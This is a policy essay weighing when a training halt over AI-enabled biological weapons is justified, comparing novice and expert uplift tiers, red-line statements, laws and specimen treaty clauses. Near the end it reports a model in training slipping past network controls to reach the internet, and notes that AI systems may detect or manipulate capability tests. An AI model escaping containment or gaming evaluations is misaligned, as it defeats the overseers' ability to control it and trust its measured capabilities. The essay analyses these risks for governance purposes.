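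A halt is more robust than a publication ban, mainly because training a leading model takes months and a great deal of computing power, while publishing one takes a single upload. If one employee or company breaks the ban, nobody can undo the release. Closed models can also help open-weight developers catch up, since others can train on their output, as someone did illicitly with one of Anthropic's strongest models. These are good reasons to worry about the ban, but they don't show that a halt is proportionate.

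A ban on publishing model weights would also have drawbacks. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that such models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix flaws. The argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can often repair a flaw quickly, and weaker in biology, because vaccines take much longer to make and distribute than software updates.

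*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an online essay, estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons might cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, about seven times Righetti's central estimate for his known-virus scenario. It still doubts that a ban is worthwhile because it concludes that the benefits of open models are larger, mainly that they reduce the later risk of humans losing control of AI. This conclusion depends on comparing two very uncertain risks, and someone who doubts that open models reduce the risk of losing control could use the same death estimate to support a ban.

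### Defences outside the model

Some defences still work when a novice has a model without safeguards, because making a biological agent requires more than information. The best known is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check the customer and the requested sequence. A novice who wants to copy a known agent may have to order DNA that closely matches an entry on an official list, so screening suits the novice tier well.

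Screening is less reliable for a novel agent. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says screening against fixed lists would be insufficient if new organisms were easy to design. It considers that ability well beyond current AI, though perhaps closer than it seems. Screening by function could help, once suppliers know how to apply it.

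AI can also help people get past screening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a Microsoft team used open-source protein design tools to evade existing biosecurity checks and then fixed the weakness. On a RAND podcast (2026), Guerra treats help with evading such controls as a separate danger from uplift and from novel weapons. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) proposes checking metadata and audit logs, as well as the sequence, before making the DNA.

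In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy that combines nine measures against attacks at least ten times the scale of COVID-19:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of customers and of materials that someone could use to make a weapon.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies and governments.
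- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, identification of the attacker and a rapid response to outbreaks.

To illustrate the reasoning behind such layers with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 novices try to make a biological agent. Model safeguards stop 80% of them, screening stops 80% of the rest, and monitoring catches half of those who remain, which leaves 20 (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5). If the novices use an open-weight model, the first layer disappears and 100 remain. Screening and monitoring still stop 90% of the attempts, but five times as many novices get through.

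The true result would probably be worse, because people who get past one layer are likely to be better than average at getting past the next. Some of the layers also don't exist yet. RAND warns that some will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. This could be used to argue for an early halt, since slower AI development would give governments time to build the missing layers.

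In October 2026 the UK government announced £165 million for biosecurity and AI, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will be an independent nonprofit, working first on detecting threats earlier and speeding up development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million, mostly in computing and model credits, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

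The lab will also get vetted access to the companies' most capable relevant models. A halt could therefore harm biosecurity itself, because the lab would miss out on better models that might have followed. The harm would probably be modest for a short halt, since the lab could keep using existing models, but it would grow as the halt continued.

### Do safeguards work as well against experts?

Safeguards seem less suited to the expert tier partly because an expert's questions may be identical to a vaccine researcher's, whereas a novice who wants to make a known weapon probably needs answers that few other users need. This weakness of safeguards against experts is the main reason for halting training only at the expert tier.

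Suppose biologists send a model a million advanced requests and 100 of them serve a weapons project. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful, so the developer would face constant pressure to loosen the filter.

Vetting users is a partial solution. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) reports that Andrew Weber, a former US official responsible for biological defence, wants only trusted researchers to have access to AI tools at this level. But vetting checks credentials better than intentions, and Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of the 2001 attacks, would presumably have passed.

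Experts backed by a state may be able to get around limits on a model's release by stealing its parameters or recruiting someone inside the developer. Guerra similarly writes that safeguards might stop someone working alone, but that by themselves "they won't slow down a sophisticated state with a bioweapons program".

The argument for halting only at the expert tier is therefore that safeguards can contain most novices but not the most capable experts. Several replies to this argument exist, and they don't all favour the same policy.

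Safeguards can contain novices only if dangerous models stay closed. Once an open-weight model reaches the novice tier, its safeguards fail against novices almost as completely as against states. An agreement that left the novice tier to safeguards would have to include some limit on publishing such models, because developers give up control of the safeguards when they release the weights.

Another reply is that safeguards have some effect on experts. The bird flu researcher had to use weaker models. Relatively few people need a model's most advanced biological capabilities, so a developer can examine each of these people more closely than it could millions of ordinary users. RAND also thinks that a higher cost or a greater chance of getting caught may deter a state programme, although such a programme is hard to block. If so, better detection and attribution could reduce the danger from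 states without a training halt.

Timing is the most awkward problem for supporters of a halt at the expert tier. A halt that began once a model had reached that tier would prevent stronger models, but the developer would still have to guard a model of the kind for which safeguards seemed inadequate. To avoid this, the halt would need a buffer like the one the Carnegie Endowment proposes, so that it began while a state would still gain little from stealing the developer's best model.

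## Which tier do international red-line statements and laws adopt?

The main international statements and laws on dangerous AI adopt neither tier. Most cover help with biological weapons in general, without specifying how skilled the user is or whether the biological agent is known. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to separating novice uplift from expert uplift, but it lets each company define its own tiers. None of these texts calls for a general halt to AI training because of biological weapons, though two would restrict the development of particular systems.

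A red line is an agreed limit on what AI systems may do or what people may do with them. Four of the texts are statements without legal force:

- IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came from a meeting in Beijing of leading scientists, including Chinese and American ones. IDAIS stands for the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
- Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) two months later. China was not among them.
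- The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which civil society groups launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The call itself mentions engineered pandemics only as a danger, and the organisers give examples of possible red lines in a separate set of questions and answers.
- The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in 2026, reports what 76 experts from 16 countries discussed at the Athens Roundtable, an AI policy conference that met in London the previous December. The red lines in the report had notable support but not full consensus.

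The other two have legal weight:

- Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers don't have to sign the code, but according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, those who do can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act.
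- The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is a state law on the most advanced models. It took effect in January 2026.

The table compares the biological part of each text. Most of them cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same sentence.

| Text | Who receives help | With what | How much help | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | "Actors" | Designing weapons of mass destruction, or violating the weapons conventions | A substantial increase in ability | Governments prevent the development and deployment of such systems |
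| AI Seoul Summit | Non-state actors | Any chemical or biological weapon, or its means of delivery | Meaningful assistance | Governments help to identify thresholds |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, weapons example | Not stated | Weapons of mass destruction | Enough to "facilitate" development | No deployment |
| The Future Society | Novices above all, but also states and other groups | Known or novel weapons | Any information that can assist | The model must not give the answer |
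| Samwald and colleagues | Malicious actors | Weapons or related materials | Significantly lower barriers or significantly greater impact | The developer proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| California Legislature | Not stated | Any such weapon | Help of expert quality that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Publication and reporting |

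### Who receives the help?

In Seoul, the ministers recognised a possible severe risk from models able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in advancing the development, production, acquisition or use of biological weapons. This wording doesn't correspond to either tier, because it classifies users by whether they work for a government rather than by skill. Non-state actors include a terrorist working alone, but also Aum Shinrikyo, which had a trained virologist and tens of millions of dollars. A private team of recent PhDs, the kind of user that Anthropic describes in CB-2, would be one too.

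The Seoul wording therefore covers much of both tiers. It leaves out state weapons programmes, which Anthropic originally wrote its expert tier to address. Two likely reasons are that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits such programmes and that governments find it easier to agree about terrorists than about each other. The ministers also cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.

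California's wording is easier to misread as adopting the expert tier. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help rather than the person who receives it, so the phrase covers a model that guides a first-year student as well as a trained virologist could.

In a press release about SB 53, the California State Senate quoted an expert working group that saw growing evidence of models contributing to weapons risks "for novices". This supports reading the law as closer to the novice tier than to the expert tier, although the law also covers an expert who receives help of the same quality.

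Expert-quality help isn't necessarily uplift, because an expert may already know the answer. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, as a California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis of the bill. An evaluator who looked only at test scores would miss that condition.

Only the Athens Roundtable participants named novices in connection with biological weapons. They worried that AI could help novices produce "known or entirely new" weapons, which covers both novice cells of the grid. But they also mentioned uplift to states, and their proposed red line refers to malicious actors in general, so their report does not support a trigger at the novice tier alone.

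The Global Call for AI Red Lines doesn't describe the user in its weapons example, although its hacking example includes large-scale attacks "accessible to novice actors". The call evidently treats skill as relevant to at least one kind of misuse, so its omission from the weapons example leaves open a real choice between novice and expert uplift.

### What counts as a dangerous weapon?

The scientists in Beijing proposed that AI should not substantially increase the ability of actors to "design" weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, this wording favours the expert tier. Someone who copies a known virus from a published method hasn't designed anything, so a model could help thousands of novices make such a copy without crossing that part of the red line.

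The rest of the sentence may close the gap. It adds "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention", which has two possible meanings:

- AI should not help actors violate the conventions. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or acquiring biological agents for hostile purposes, whatever their origin, so this would cover known, enhanced and novel agents alike.
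- AI systems should not themselves violate the conventions. This would add little, because only states are parties to them.

The broader meaning makes more sense and is probably what the scientists intended. Even then, a terrorist can't strictly violate a treaty between states, though the Convention requires each state to prohibit such activities on its territory. The weapons example in the later Global Call uses the narrower meaning, referring to AI systems that "violate" the conventions. Whether it covers novices therefore depends entirely on whether helping a novice copy a known agent counts as helping to develop a weapon.

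Several participants in the Athens Roundtable wanted to base red lines on the existing conventions, partly through court rulings that apply them to AI. They feared a new treaty would be weaker. This approach would avoid the dispute over whether an altered H5N1 virus is novel, since the Biological Weapons Convention applies either way. But the Convention distinguishes weapons work from peaceful research mainly by purpose, and an AI model can help with either. Judges would still have to decide how much help a model may give.

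Biology also has no equivalent of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the chemical weapons convention. According to the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the OPCW began to list ways people could misuse AI for chemical weapons in a March 2026 report. Governments would have to find or create a body to do the same for biological weapons.

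The EU code (Samwald et al.) is the clearest on this question. It requires every signatory to assess the risk that its model enables biological attacks or accidents. A model could do so by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.

These two dangers match Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and a higher ceiling of harm better than they match the companies' tiers. The novice tier roughly corresponds to lower barriers, although a model could also lower barriers for a team of biologists who lack a particular specialist. The expert tier roughly corresponds to greater impact, but impact can increase without a novel agent. A model could help a trained group spread a known agent to ten times as many people, and neither OpenAI's High threshold nor Anthropic's CB-2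 would cover that case.

The code is therefore broader than the companies' frameworks, but it doesn't set its own thresholds. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that its model has not reached. OpenAI and Anthropic could both meet these requirements with their existing definitions, even though their expert tiers are very different.

If a company must always have a tier that its models have not reached, it has to write a higher one whenever a model reaches the top tier, so it always has a next warning point. That is reasonable for continuous risk management, but a treaty with the same rule would have no fixed point at which to stop training.

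### Has AI already crossed the line?

The texts describe the amount of help with words such as "substantially", "meaningfully" and "significantly", much as companies do, without attaching a number to any of them. "Facilitate", in the Global Call's example, is weaker. The Athens participants' "can assist" is the weakest, and even a good microbiology textbook would meet it, because it contains information that can assist a malicious actor.

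Some critics of the Global Call object that its weapons example is not a red line, and that existing models have arguably crossed it. They think a red line needs an identifiable threshold and drastic action once someone crosses it. One critic illustrated this by inventing other "red lines" in the same form, such as a ban on developing AI that takes water from communities with shortages, which sounds firm but doesn't specify when the ban would apply.

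Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 supports this objection, because it is hard to see how a model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors without facilitating weapons development. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite, as a reason for urgency, that companies rated the biological misuse potential of their newest models in 2025 as medium to high. Someone who takes those ratings at face value could reasonably conclude that models had already crossed the line when the campaign began.

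The answer also depends on whether evaluators test a model with its safeguards on. The Seoul ministers referred to capabilities that could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations", so their description applies to the model without safeguards. Mythos 5 probably fits it, since well-resourced threat actors include non-state groups. The Global Call's example applies to deployed systems, and a system whose classifiers reliably block dangerous requests arguably doesn't facilitate anything. Fable 5, the restricted version of the model underlying Mythos 5, might therefore not cross that line. This distinction doesn't hold for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

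California's standard could give yet another result. Test scores and specialists' ratings suggest that recent models may already provide expert-level help, at least for parts of a project. But the law also requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties, and this evidence doesn't show that the models created one.

The law's minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far lower than CB-2's threshold of harm comparable to COVID-19. That minimum may work for deciding which risks a company must report, but as a trigger for a halt it would include toxins that could never cause an epidemic.

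In response to the objection, the organisers say they don't endorse any particular red line. They want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions, and they suggest harmonising and strengthening the thresholds that companies already use. Some supporters add that a threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. Nuclear and aviation regulators could have set their limits ten times higher or lower, but a limit still gives everyone a point at which to act. A technical body could define the details outside the treaty and update them as the science improves.

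That is a fair defence of a campaign that needed former presidents and rival scientists to sign the same statement. It is less convincing as an account of what governments would be agreeing to, because the choice of tier affects when they would have to act, and two governments could sign the weapons example while expecting opposite results. An agreement to act once developers could no longer rule out novice uplift would have required action in 2025, while no model would have triggered the current CB-2 threshold according to its developer.

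A numerical threshold would also help only if someone could measure it. The Athens participants recommended controlled uplift studies only for measuring whether AI can manipulate people, not for biological weapons, where researchers had already run several.

The EU code has a different weakness, which is that some of its duties depend on what other models can do. Under the code, a developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft if at least one public open-weight model is more capable. This exemption makes some sense, since a thief could download the better model instead. But once an open-weight model with strong biological capabilities is public, developers of slightly weaker models no longer have a security duty, even if their models are as dangerous as before.

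Developers also get lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. A model can qualify as the older one if it was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, the developer knows enough about it, and the developer has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 was on the market by then, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the novice tier. Opus 4 could still serve as the older model if its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable.

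### Do any of the texts call for a halt?

The IDAIS scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to adopt matching rules against crossing the red lines. An international audit would check each country's rules. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets, "effectively preventing development and deployment of systems that breach red lines".

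This would prohibit certain systems, not all training of more capable models. A developer could continue if it showed convincingly, such as by rigorous tests or mathematical proofs, that its next model would not cross a line. That burden of proof could make the prohibition close to a general halt. Leading developers already say they can't rule out that their models help novices make known agents, so they could hardly prove that a stronger model wouldn't substantially help anyone violate the Biological Weapons Convention. If governments applied only the part about designing weapons, developers might find compliance easier to prove, at least for novices.

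The EU code also covers development. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or can foresee that it soon won't, it must first take measures such as keeping the model off the market or withdrawing it, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the developer must repeat the process until the risk is acceptable.

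The code requires signatories to act on foreseeable risk, which gives it something like the buffer that the Carnegie Endowment proposed. Signatories must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that any of their models has reached. But a pause under the code would apply to only one developer's model, and better safeguards could end it. A company could therefore keep developing a model at the expert tier if it had made a good case for its safeguards.

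The company makes that judgement itself. It usually has to involve independent evaluators and explain its reasons to the European AI Office, which is more scrutiny than OpenAI's or Anthropic's own framework requires. However, the code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and when something important changes afterwards. Lighter tests are enough earlier in development, so a dangerous capability could appear during training and go unnoticed until the company prepared the model for sale.

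SB 53 contains no comparable condition on development. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical incidents, and it extends whistleblower protections. The definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from developing or storing a model, so it covers harm from a model stolen before release. But a developer that identifies such a risk doesn't have to stop training. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as building evidence for future regulation "without freezing" the technology.

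The ministers in Seoul planned only to identify thresholds, and hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. Sixteen months after Seoul, the Global Call was still asking governments to agree on shared thresholds.

The Global Call's organisers and the Athens Roundtable's participants were willing to restrict development for some dangers, but not explicitly for biological weapons. The Global Call's example for weapons is a ban on deployment, while its examples for self-replication and for systems that people can't shut down are bans on development. The Athens participants discussed thresholds that might justify "stopping development entirely", but only for the risk of losing control of AI. For biological weapons, they proposed that models should not give dangerous answers.

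The difference is probably deliberate, because a model that escapes human control could cause harm before anyone releases it, whereas developers can use deployment safeguards against people who want help with weapons.

The Global Call's organisers cite OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold in hacking as an example of a red line that a company has put into practice. OpenAI makes nearly the same promise for biology. Governments could adopt that promise as a biological red line, which would place the halt at the expert tier and keep the ambiguities of OpenAI's wording.

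Any such agreement would need the United States and China. The organisers report that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for AI guardrails at their 2026 summit, but the specific US-China agreement they cite concerns human control of nuclear weapons. Experts at the Athens Roundtable saw rivalry between the two powers as a major obstacle to a new binding treaty, and thought the military value of biological and other unconventional weapons gave states another reason not to accept limits.

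## How would a halt clause keyed to each tier work in practice?

A halt clause needs a trigger, a standard of proof, a list of the work that must stop and a condition for starting again. In the closest precedent, which comes from cybersecurity, OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026 after signs that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It restarted its largest training run before formally finding that Astra had reached the threshold.

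### The Astra pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at this point while it worked out safeguards. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. But much of its work continued during the pause.

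| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it until 28 August |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Paused it until it met them |
| Work on Astra that already met the rules | Continued it |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued most of them under stricter controls |

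The new rules cut risky work off from the internet and required constant monitoring of what the models did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Safety research was among the first work to move into these isolated environments, so it could restart early.

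Work on Astra slowed in August because OpenAI was uncertain whether the model met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that it did. In the same post, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release, and it began releasing the model two days later. If its framework had required proof before any pause, the pause would have started on 1 September, four days after the largest run had resumed.

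The episode does not isolate the threshold's effect, though. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model, although it had told reporters in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown on Astra itself. The break-in and the framework probably both contributed, and nobody outside the company can tell how much OpenAI would have paused without the break-in.

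The precedent also fits biology less well than the matching wording of OpenAI's thresholds suggests. OpenAI had reason to stop training because a model that is good at hacking can do damage during training by breaking out of its test environment. A model that can design a virus can't make one from inside a data centre. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that someone has to get materials and equipment and do the laboratory work.

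Before release, the main biological dangers are therefore theft of the model and misuse by the developer's own staff. A company whose model reached Critical in biology could reasonably say that it needed better security rather than a pause in training. The case for halting training over biological risk has to rest mostly on the danger of later, stronger models, a danger that OpenAI's August pause did not address.

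OpenAI's broadest stop followed an incident rather than a crossed threshold. On 20 September, a model in training got around network controls and reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. The stop lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. An incident like this is easier to act on than a capability finding because nobody disputes that it happened, but in biology the equivalent might be an outbreak.

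### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave three reasons for replacing that promise:

- The evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial, and stronger models were available before the trial ended.
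- Governments had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND has described the highest level of security for model parameters, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

The worry behind these reasons was that a company that paused alone would leave the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was unsure whether its models had reached the thresholds, so it had only a weak case to make to others. A treaty keyed to the same thresholds would be subject to the same uncertainty, but its drafters could at least decide in advance how to handle it.

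Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply only to models that can automate AI research, so neither biological tier triggers them. They also apply only when Anthropic clearly leads, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. In the first case, the duty to delay ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

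The promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation.

An international halt would change that situation by making rivals stop too. OpenAI similarly cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). But Anthropic's chief executive still objects to stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. A halt that those states verifiably joined would answer the first argument but not the other two.

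### Three specimen clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, and no government has proposed them. Each gives two standards of proof in square brackets, and the parties would have to choose one.

> **Novice clause.** If the treaty body [cannot rule out] [has demonstrated] that a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make a known agent, compared with the tools of 2021, each party shall stop the training of more capable models.

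> **Expert clause.** If the treaty body [cannot rule out] [has demonstrated] that a model enables a trained, well-resourced team to make a novel or enhanced agent that it could not make with the tools of 2023, each party shall stop training more capable models.

> **Staged clause.** If a model meets the condition in the novice clause, each party shall prevent its release without tested safeguards and prevent the publication of its parameters. If a model meets the condition in the expert clause, each party shall stop the training of more capable models.

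The table shows the date each duty would have begun if one of these clauses had been in force since May 2025 and the treaty body had held the evidence that is now public.

| Clause | "Cannot be ruled out" | "Demonstrated" |
|---|---|---|
| Novice clause | Halt in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | No halt by December 2026 |
| Expert clause | Perhaps a halt in June 2026, with Claude Mythos 5 | No halt by December 2026 |
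| Staged clause | Release duties in May 2025, perhaps a halt in June 2026 | No duties by December 2026 |

If the clause halts training when uplift "cannot be ruled out", moving the trigger from the novice tier to the expert tier delays the halt by about 13 months. Keeping the trigger at the novice tier but requiring that uplift be demonstrated delays it by at least 18 months, and the delay is still growing. Under that requirement, neither tier would have triggered a halt yet, so the choice of tier would have made no difference so far. So the standard of proof can matter at least as much as the tier.

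The June 2026 date depends on who decides whether Mythos 5 reached the expert tier. Anthropic found that it fell short of CB-2, and if the treaty body had accepted that finding, nothing would have happened. But the specimen clause also covers enhanced agents, for which Mythos 5 may be most useful, and Anthropic's evidence came from a few small teams and panels. A cautious body could easily have concluded that it couldn't rule out the expert tier.

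Both extreme results look hard to defend. A halt in May 2025 would have prevented nearly every leading model since then because of a danger that the Active Site laboratory trial later failed to confirm. Its one scientific advantage would have been that the models in the trial were still the best in existence when the results came out. At the other extreme, the staged clause with a "demonstrated" standard would not yet have required even the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted voluntarily in 2025.

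The two halves of the staged clause can use different standards of evidence. Drafters could apply release duties when nobody can rule out that a model has reached the novice tier, but require stronger evidence before halting training, because a mistaken release limit does much less harm than a mistaken halt and is easier to reverse.

### Turning a standard of proof into a number

"Cannot be ruled out" is also imprecise, because nobody can rule anything out completely. The Active Site trial illustrates how numerical standards would work. It estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

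If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a rough calculation gives the probability that the true benefit is at least a given size. The table applies three possible standards to this probability: above 5% for "cannot be ruled out", above 50% for "more likely than not", and above 95% for "demonstrated".

| Size of the benefit | Probability | Cannot be ruled out | More likely than not | Demonstrated |
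|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase | 85% | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least 1.5 times | 42% | Yes | No | No |
| At least 2 times | 13% | Yes | No | No |
| At least 3 times | 1% | No | No | No |

If "significant" means doubling a novice's chances, the trial leaves the novice tier open under the weakest standard, but if it means tripling them, the trial rules the tier out. These figures cover single tasks with models from mid-2025, so they don't establish whether any current model reaches the tier. But they show that governments could agree on every fact in a trial and still disagree about whether to halt, unless the treaty fixes both numbers.

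This calculation isn't possible for expert uplift, because no one has run a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists. At that tier, the choice of standard mostly determines whom missing evidence counts against. One untested step is enough to prevent a halt if uplift must be "demonstrated", but it counts against the developer if the standard is "cannot be ruled out".

### Could rival states agree that a model has reached the novice tier?

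Rival governments don't have to trust each other much to agree about novice uplift, because each can repeat the other's experiment. The work uses harmless materials, and the measure is simply how many people finish. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the most demanding version of such a test a "limit eval", in which a model guides an amateur through all of a safe task as hard as making a weapon. This is expensive, but it tests something close to the capability governments care about.

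A visiting team could run the trial through supervised access to the model, with the safeguards off, without receiving its parameters. The trial would cost little compared with a halt, and each side could pay for its own. Active Site spent $1.9 million on 153 participants, so at the same rate a trial with 500 people, about the number needed to detect a doubling, would cost around $6 million.

Delay is a bigger problem. The Active Site results came out about eight months after the laboratory work began, and governments would also need months to agree on a study design. At a 2025 expert meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant pointed out that research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022.

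The governments would also have to agree beforehand on who counts as a novice. Otherwise, a government could recruit complete beginners to make a halt less likely, or biology graduates to make one more likely. Publishing a shared design before the trial starts would remove most of this freedom.

If the baseline moves, a government could also influence the result by letting its companies publish a strong open-weight model, which would make every later model look safer. The specimen clauses therefore fix the baseline year.

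### Could they agree about the expert tier?

Evidence about expert uplift is much harder to share. To convince a rival that a model can help make a new pathogen, a government might have to reveal the model's best plans, which could help the rival's own weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists suggests publishing general findings and passing sensitive details through protected channels. That could work among allies, but the United States and China may each be most worried about the people who would receive those details.

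If a government shares only its conclusion, its rival has to take the word of a few specialists it didn't choose. The specialists may also disagree in good faith. American reviewers split 12 to 6 over publishing one of the altered H5N1 studies, although they all served on the same board and could examine the actual research. An international panel would instead be judging what a model might help someone make.

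A harmless design test could check part of the question. A team without a leading specialist could use the model to design a new bacteriophage with properties that the treaty body chose in advance, then show that the phage works. Both governments could watch. But neither success nor failure would prove whether the model could do the same for a human pathogen.

Rival countries would also have opposing interests in whether a finding stands. The specimen clauses stop the training only of models more capable than the one that triggered the halt, so a country that was behind could keep training until it caught up. It would therefore gain from a finding that the leader's model had crossed the threshold. If the clause froze every country at its current level, the leader would keep its advantage and the country behind would want the finding overturned. A repeatable trial limits how much these motives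 can affect a finding of novice uplift, but little limits their effect on a finding of expert uplift.

### Hidden capability and moving definitions

A developer can make a model look weaker by testing it badly, for example by giving it too little time or by using participants who don't know how to question it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a promise not to underestimate capabilities in this way among the elements that company policies share. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests themselves. A developer could also keep its strongest model secret.

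If a halt requires "demonstrated" uplift, a developer can avoid one by not running good tests, whereas if a halt applies whenever uplift "cannot be ruled out", the developer needs good tests to clear its model. Under either standard, though, a developer would have less reason to publish an awkward finding if publication could stop its training. Anthropic might not have written that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced groups if doing so would have triggered a halt.

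Outside inspectors are the usual answer. Amodei wants evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants government agencies or licensed third parties to carry out mandatory tests. This could work well within one country, but it is hard to imagine American companies giving Chinese inspectors that access, or Chinese companies giving it to American inspectors. Amodei's proposals also include protecting model parameters and research secrets from China. Both sides might accept inspectors from countries without leading developers, but those countries would need specialists who could recognise a problem.

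The inspectors would also need a way to tell whether a new model is "more capable". OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different developers' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

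It is also unclear which training a halt covers. OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's November delay affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A treaty that stopped only pretraining would let developers keep improving their existing models.

Governments might also try to change the definition as a model approached it, as companies have already done with theirs. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 two weeks before it published its verdict on Mythos 5, and OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework once its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Both companies had respectable reasons, and a government would presumably have some too.

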